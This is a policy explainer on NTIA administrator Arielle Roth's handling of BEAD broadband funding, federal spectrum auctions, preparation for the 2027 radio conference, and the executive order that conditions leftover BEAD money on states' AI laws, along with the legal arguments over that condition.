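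In May 2026 Roth went to Ogallala, Nebraska, to mark one of the program's first connections. A fixed wireless company using unlicensed frequencies had connected customers within months of the plan's approval, although the law allows four years. The old rules would have put that company at a disadvantage, so the case supports Roth's claim that technology-neutral rules get people connected faster. It is weaker evidence about the fiber projects that make up most of the program, since fiber takes longer to build. In October Broadband Breakfast reported Arkansas's first BEAD payment. Brightspeed is due to bring fiber to more than 13,700 homes and businesses there.

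Roth said at Hudson that the results would leave "every American connected", but in September 2026 NTIA announced another round for locations that earlier rounds had missed, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

### The House hearing of June 2026

Democrats on the subcommittee argued that the Trump administration had rewritten BEAD to benefit Elon Musk's Starlink. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the full committee, called the overhaul "inexcusable" and said it had raised costs for the people it connected. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) describes the exchanges.

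The overhaul helped satellite companies. NTIA had ranked them in the lowest tier, and they are now due to serve nearly a million locations. Roth's figures do not separate Starlink from its competitors, but SpaceX is a major winner. Roth's general defense is that her predecessors wanted as much fiber as possible, while she wants everyone connected. Broadband Breakfast's *Arielle Roth Says NTIA Won’t Allow State Rules to Undermine BEAD Success* (2026) reports these remarks, which she made at the Brookings Institution that February.

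There is less evidence that the purpose was to help Musk. Early in 2026, SpaceX asked states to add terms to its contracts, including looser monitoring of its service, and argued that rules written for ground-based networks could make its participation "untenable". StateScoop reported that NTIA replied that companies could not rewrite the program's terms, and Lutnick rejected the request at a Senate hearing. An agency acting on Starlink's behalf would probably have been more accommodating, though SpaceX had already gained far more from the change in bidding rules than it lost by being refused these terms.

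Pallone also said that companies were surrendering their awards "one after the other" because NTIA kept changing the requirements. Roth replied that changes had affected about 1 percent of locations, which would be roughly 40,000, and that companies had several reasons for withdrawing. NTIA had found replacements in about a dozen states. One percent is a small loss, but most companies had not started building, and Roth's promise to limit defaults will be harder to keep during construction.

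Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, doubted it was a coincidence that California and Illinois, two of the most Democratic states, were the last without approval. Roth denied that anyone had told her to slow California's approval or that NTIA was holding the state to a different standard. Both states were approved within two months. California's net neutrality law alone does not explain the wait, because NTIA had already approved other states with similar laws.

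### Moving federal spectrum to commercial use

Roth's other large task is finding federal spectrum to auction. The budget law of July 2025 requires NTIA to find 200 megahertz by July 2027 and another 300 megahertz by July 2029. Megahertz measure the width of a band of spectrum, and wider bands can carry more data.

The agencies that use a band first write plans to study it. A technical panel and NTIA review the plans, and Congress gets 60 days to examine them. The White House budget office can then release money from the Spectrum Relocation Fund, which pays agencies for this work. The agencies study whether they could share the band or move their equipment to other frequencies, and NTIA uses the results to decide what the government can give up. After that, the FCC writes auction rules and sells the licenses.

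Roth (2026) defended this slow sequence to CTIA, the mobile carriers' trade group. She said that if nobody knows how or when an agency will leave a band, companies will bid less or the auction may not be feasible.

On 31 July 2026 NTIA cleared the last of the agencies' study plans for the 4.4 gigahertz band, which covers roughly 500 megahertz. About fifteen agencies use the band, and the Defense and Justice Departments are the largest users. Roth said that all four bands under review were "now advancing simultaneously", which she called a historic first. For this band, though, the "milestone" came early in the process, since NTIA had only cleared the plans for the studies and the agencies still had to wait for their money. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Clears Remaining 4.4 GigaHertz Study Plans* (2026) sets out the remaining steps.

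Carriers like the 4.4 GHz band because it is close to frequencies they already use, so adding it to their networks would require fewer new sites than higher frequencies would. NTIA has indicated that up to 400 megahertz could go to auction. CTIA wants exclusive licenses, while a rival group wants commercial users to share the band. FCC chairman Brendan Carr has said that any auction is years away, according to *Carriers, Sharing Proponents Publish Dueling Reports on 4.4 GHz* (Neenan, 2026).

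By the summer of 2026, NTIA had identified only 5 of the 200 megahertz due by July 2027. Those 5 megahertz are in a band near 1.6 gigahertz that carries weather data, and NTIA was studying an adjacent 15 megahertz. The 2.7 gigahertz band could supply up to 200 megahertz, and the agencies that use it, including the Federal Aviation Administration, had obtained money for their studies by June. The FCC plans to auction that band in 2028.

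The first deadline therefore depends largely on the 7 gigahertz band, where NTIA is studying 275 megahertz that the military uses. *NTIA on Track to Finish Spectrum Study by December* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in October NTIA expected to finish the study by December and thought the FCC would propose auction rules soon afterward. If most of the band is usable, NTIA will meet its first target from this study alone.

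Senator Cantwell had wanted the studies of this band finished before any decision. NTIA is doing the study, but in December 2025, a year before the results were due, President Trump ordered the agency to start identifying frequencies in the band for full-power commercial licenses. The study can still affect how much spectrum the military gives up and on what terms, though the order makes it harder for NTIA to conclude that the band should stay as it is.

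Roth has made federal spectrum policy somewhat easier to follow. She had found it a "black box" as a Senate staffer, and in 2026 NTIA launched spectrum.gov, which tracks the status of each band. Derek Khlopin, deputy associate administrator in NTIA's Office of Spectrum Management, also speaks about the work at industry events.

### Preparing for the 2027 radio conference

The next World Radiocommunication Conference will take place in Shanghai in 2027. Roth has called for protections in the agreement with China so that American delegates can attend without surveillance or interference. At an International Telecommunication Union meeting in Geneva in May 2026, she encouraged friendly governments to seek the posts of chair and vice chair, which she considers especially important because China is the host.

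About 80 percent of the agenda concerns satellites. NTIA held a training session in Ghana that May for more than 20 African countries, which form one of the conference's largest voting blocs, on how the decisions could affect satellite speeds and coverage. Roth told the House that the United States was submitting its positions to the regional preparatory body for the Americas far earlier than it had before the 2023 conference.

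Roth had promised senators unified American positions, but agreement on the 7 gigahertz band is difficult. The carriers want the conference to identify the band for mobile service, which would encourage manufacturers to build equipment for it. Roth sees the band as an alternative to China's plans to use 6 gigahertz for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Cable companies and makers of unlicensed equipment such as Wi-Fi want to hold off. As of late July 2026, the two sides still disagreed about what the American delegation should ask for.

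## What is Roth's role in federal policy on state AI laws?

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to discourage states from regulating artificial intelligence. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel state laws, so Trump relied partly on the threat of withholding federal money. The order requires NTIA, which Roth leads, to issue a policy notice that would deny leftover BEAD funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. NTIA had not published the notice by early December 2026.

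### What the order requires

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, not Roth, decides which state AI laws count as onerous under the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He had 90 days to consult four White House advisers and publish a review of state AI laws. The order cites the statute that sets out NTIA's functions as the legal authority for the review, so Roth's staff may well work on it.

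"Onerous" has no precise definition. A law qualifies if it conflicts with the goal of a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI, which Congress has yet to write. At a minimum, Lutnick must list laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Trump singled out only one law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might push models into giving false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

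A leaked draft had also attacked California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to create safety protocols, but the signed version does not mention the law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, still thought Lutnick would probably target SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, also pointed out that the exemption for child-safety laws covers only a bill the White House was to propose to Congress, so it does not protect a state's broadband money.

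Roth had the same 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to issue a notice setting the conditions for receiving BEAD's remaining money. In it, she had to make any state with a listed law ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". She also had to explain how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws threatens BEAD networks and the AI services that depend on them.

The wording about federal law leaves NTIA a lot to decide. If federal law does not allow NTIA to withhold BEAD money over AI rules, the notice could end up not excluding any state. If federal law allows some withholding, NTIA must work out whether a state loses all of the money or only part, and whether the state could keep it by promising not to enforce the AI law at issue. The order explicitly lets agencies accept such a promise for other federal grants, but the BEAD paragraph does not mention this option.

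### The 2025 proposal in Congress

Ted Cruz had already tried to pass a similar policy in June 2025, when he proposed using the Republican budget bill to tie BEAD money to a pause on state AI laws. Bullock explains that under the final drafts, states would have risked their BEAD funding only if they accepted a share of $500 million in new money.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove even that version of the pause after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025). The administration failed to get a ban on state AI laws into a second bill later that year. Cruz defended the executive order at its signing.

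Trump's order is broader than the final drafts of Cruz's proposal because it threatens money that NTIA had already allocated to the states, whether or not they accept anything new. It also has a weaker legal basis, since Congress can attach new conditions to its own grants but an agency needs authority from Congress to do so.

### Where the leftover money came from

Under the 2021 law, states can use non-deployment funds to connect institutions such as schools and libraries, wire apartment buildings, map coverage, and help people get online. NTIA can also approve "any use determined necessary" for the program's goals (Roll Call, *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds*, 2026).

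Lutnick's overhaul of BEAD raised the total to about $21 billion, which Roth calls savings. Three senior House Democrats, Frank Pallone, Doris Matsui and Yvette Clarke, agreed that the overhaul had produced the money but attributed it to "cheap, ephemeral, and less reliable" technologies. In a letter to Roth, they said states would need the money to deal with defaults and gaps in coverage (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2026). If they are right, the overhaul has only deferred some costs, which the states will have to pay later.

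The same overhaul withdrew approval for all non-deployment spending. Before a state can use the money, NTIA must therefore issue guidance on permitted uses and find that the state's AI laws do not disqualify it.

New Mexico, for example, has a BEAD allocation of $675 million, and in June 2026 NTIA had yet to release $293 million of that, or about 43 percent. The state wants to use that money to train workers and connect schools and libraries, among other things. Jeff Lopez, who runs the state's broadband office, told legislators that his staff had reviewed New Mexico's laws and found none that conflicted with the order, but that new AI rules could put the money at risk.

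Lopez's office had advised legislators on AI bills earlier in the year and offered to do so again. Tara Lujan, a Democratic state representative, welcomed the advice but said the state should not have to "curtail what we need to do" (Davis, 2026, *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding*). So the order was already affecting how New Mexico considered AI bills, although NTIA had not excluded any state and there was no notice to challenge in court.

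The pressure is probably greatest on states like this one. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, argued during the 2025 fight that small rural states need BEAD money, while California and New York can afford to forgo it and keep their technology laws. Still, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026 that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

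### The missed deadlines

On 2 December 2025, nine days before Trump signed the order, Roth said NTIA was "operating under the assumption" that states would get to use their savings. The agency promised guidance for early 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Approves 9 BEAD Plans, Promises Early 2026 Guidance on Non-Deployment Funds* (2025).

Five days before the March deadline, Roth announced a delay. NTIA had held three listening sessions with more than 1,700 attendees and received 188 written comments, and she said it needed more time to review them. *Statement by Assistant Secretary Roth on NTIA’s Approach* (Roth, 2026) did not mention AI. But Lutnick's list of onerous laws was also late, and *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported that it had still not appeared in late April. Without the list, Roth could not have said which states were ineligible.

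Roth discussed the money again on 10 March at the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. She wanted states to show measurable results for what they spent. Some had speculated that Lutnick would rather return the money to the Treasury, which Roth said would take an act of Congress. Lutnick had promised senators in February that he would spend it as the statute requires.

NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, gave the most specific account of the AI condition at a separate conference. Broadband Breakfast reported her saying that it would target "a handful of states", and only for laws that directly affect "the development and success of AI". That would be a narrow reading, since at least 38 states had passed laws regulating AI by the time Trump signed the order. It could still involve a lot of money if those states included California or New York.

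Officials kept changing the promised date. In April, Lutnick told senators to expect a plan within two months, and Roth told a conference of rural providers that it would take a few months. On 30 June, she told a House subcommittee that the guidance would come "this summer".

On 3 September, NTIA announced only part of it, a new round of bidding for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. Some are missing from the FCC's maps. In other cases, a provider wrongly reported that it offered service, or a company defaulted under another subsidy program. NTIA will list the newly eligible locations for states to check. States can invite bids once NTIA has approved their corrections.

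StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds* cites an early estimate by a center at New York Law School that the round could cover about 1.1 million locations, with $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion available. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for other uses. The Benton Institute expected the round to extend the program by at least nine months.

The new round also reduces how much money the AI condition could affect. Trump's order makes states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", but this round pays for deployment, so those states can probably take part. However, the order also lets NTIA set conditions on all the remaining money.

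The day after the announcement, NTIA said further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). Later that month, six senators urged the agency not to make states wait. They included Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, and Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat who helped negotiate the broadband part of the 2021 law. They called the new round "a worthy goal" but said NTIA could release the other money at the same time. They wrote that job training, telehealth and help for rural small businesses had support in both parties.

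Roth next spoke publicly on the subject in October, when she discussed the new round. She said state broadband directors had stressed "the importance of getting this right". Neenan reported that NTIA was waiting for new FCC coverage maps before starting.

In November the California Public Utilities Commission accepted $1.4 billion of BEAD money but wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms of its grant agreement were vague and did not override state laws. Advocacy groups had urged the state to refuse the money because they feared for those laws. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). California might also take money that comes with an AI condition and dispute the terms, but only if NTIA offers it the money.

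### What Roth has said about AI

Roth has said little about whether states should regulate AI. At the June 2026 hearing, Matsui, a California Democrat, asked whether NTIA would withhold money from states that regulated AI. Roth replied that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that there was "no final decision" on the policy notice. She would not "prejudge outcomes" before NTIA finished its review, and she promised that the result would "comply with the law".

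In this answer, Roth did not say whether she thinks the law permits the condition. She may not have been able to give any other answer, since she works for the president who ordered the notice and the notice's contents depend on a list that Lutnick controls.

Her other remarks on AI concern networks. At a Politico event in March 2026, she talked about AI-driven networks as part of 6G and called technological superiority and national security "two sides of the same coin". In July she spoke at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA’s Roth Calls Technological Neutrality the Right Policy Approach Confirmed by History* previewed her argument that the government should avoid picking technologies as AI spreads through 6G networks. She makes the same argument against favoring fiber.

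News coverage of Roth's talks at the Brookings Institution and the Technology Policy Institute early that year reports no view from her on regulating AI or on its dangers. She did mention concerns about other technology at Brookings, where she said she had grown skeptical of educational technology and worried about children's "excessive screen time", according to Broadband Breakfast.

NTIA published more about AI risk before Roth arrived. Its *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024 recommended more disclosure by AI developers and independent audits of high-risk systems. A second report that July advised the government to monitor open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for signs of danger, but not to restrict them for the time being. Neither report was binding, but NTIA has gone from recommending more disclosure about AI to working on a policy that could penalize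 states for requiring some kinds of it.

### The arguments over the funding condition

Trump mainly argues that fifty sets of AI rules are harder to comply with than one, especially for start-ups. He also says that some states force "ideological bias" into AI models and that some regulate conduct beyond their borders. NetChoice, a technology trade group, welcomed the order for similar reasons, saying the federal government is the right regulator for a product sold across state lines.

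Compliance costs are a reasonable argument for Congress to pass a national law, but they don't explain why a state's AI rules should affect its broadband grant. Matsui made this objection at the hearing, saying that in the 2021 law Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". She said California should not have to choose between its AI laws and connecting rural communities. Roth made a similar argument against the FCC in 2016.

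The order tries to supply the missing link between state AI laws and BEAD by requiring NTIA to describe how fragmented AI laws could harm BEAD networks. One could argue that people pay for fast connections partly to use AI services, so a state that drives those services away makes a rural network less profitable. Network operators also use AI, and a strict enough law could raise their costs. But Bullock found it hard to imagine how a law requiring transparency from AI companies would significantly affect broadband construction. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute saw a contradiction in cutting BEAD's fiber projects and then wanting the program to promote AI.

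The link between the AI condition and BEAD matters because the Constitution requires conditions on federal grants to states to relate to the program's purpose and not be coercive. Sean Conway, a former NTIA general counsel, told Broadband Breakfast that the most interesting legal question would be how the notice makes that link. He also thought the 2021 law gives NTIA's head a lot of leeway, so a claim that Roth had exceeded her authority might be difficult to win.

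States can point to a November 2025 ruling by a federal court in Rhode Island against the Transportation Department, which had required states to help enforce immigration law in return for transportation grants. The court ruled that the requirement exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions.

A BEAD case would be harder to bring. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the statute that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency actions. In lawsuits under the BEAD law, Congress allowed courts to overturn NTIA's decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that withholding money over AI laws falls outside the BEAD law, so this limit doesn't apply. Bullock says that courts sometimes accept such arguments but that the exception is narrow. He still gave states "at least a decent chance", and Blair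 Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, gave them a "material chance".

The states' argument about what Congress authorized seems stronger than their chances of a quick ruling. Levin and Conway both thought some states would accept the condition to get their money sooner. Pallone, Matsui and Clarke warned Roth that any withholding over AI laws could tie up BEAD in years of litigation. They called such withholding "blatantly unlawful" and an impoundment, meaning a refusal to spend money Congress has appropriated.

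### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Pallone and Matsui are the senior Democrats on the House committee and subcommittee that oversee NTIA, so they would normally become chairs in January 2027. In March 2026, they complained that NTIA had not answered their November 2025 letter. As chairs, they could schedule hearings and, under the committee's rules, subpoena documents.

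Democrats have promised technology investigations into subjects including AI companies, the FCC, and Elon Musk and Starlink. Lau and colleagues do not list NTIA separately, but an inquiry into Starlink could easily extend to the BEAD awards to satellite companies.

Ending the funding condition by law would be harder. Matsui has co-sponsored a bill to repeal the executive order, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. That is possible, given the 99–1 vote in 2025, but Republicans would have to oppose the president directly.
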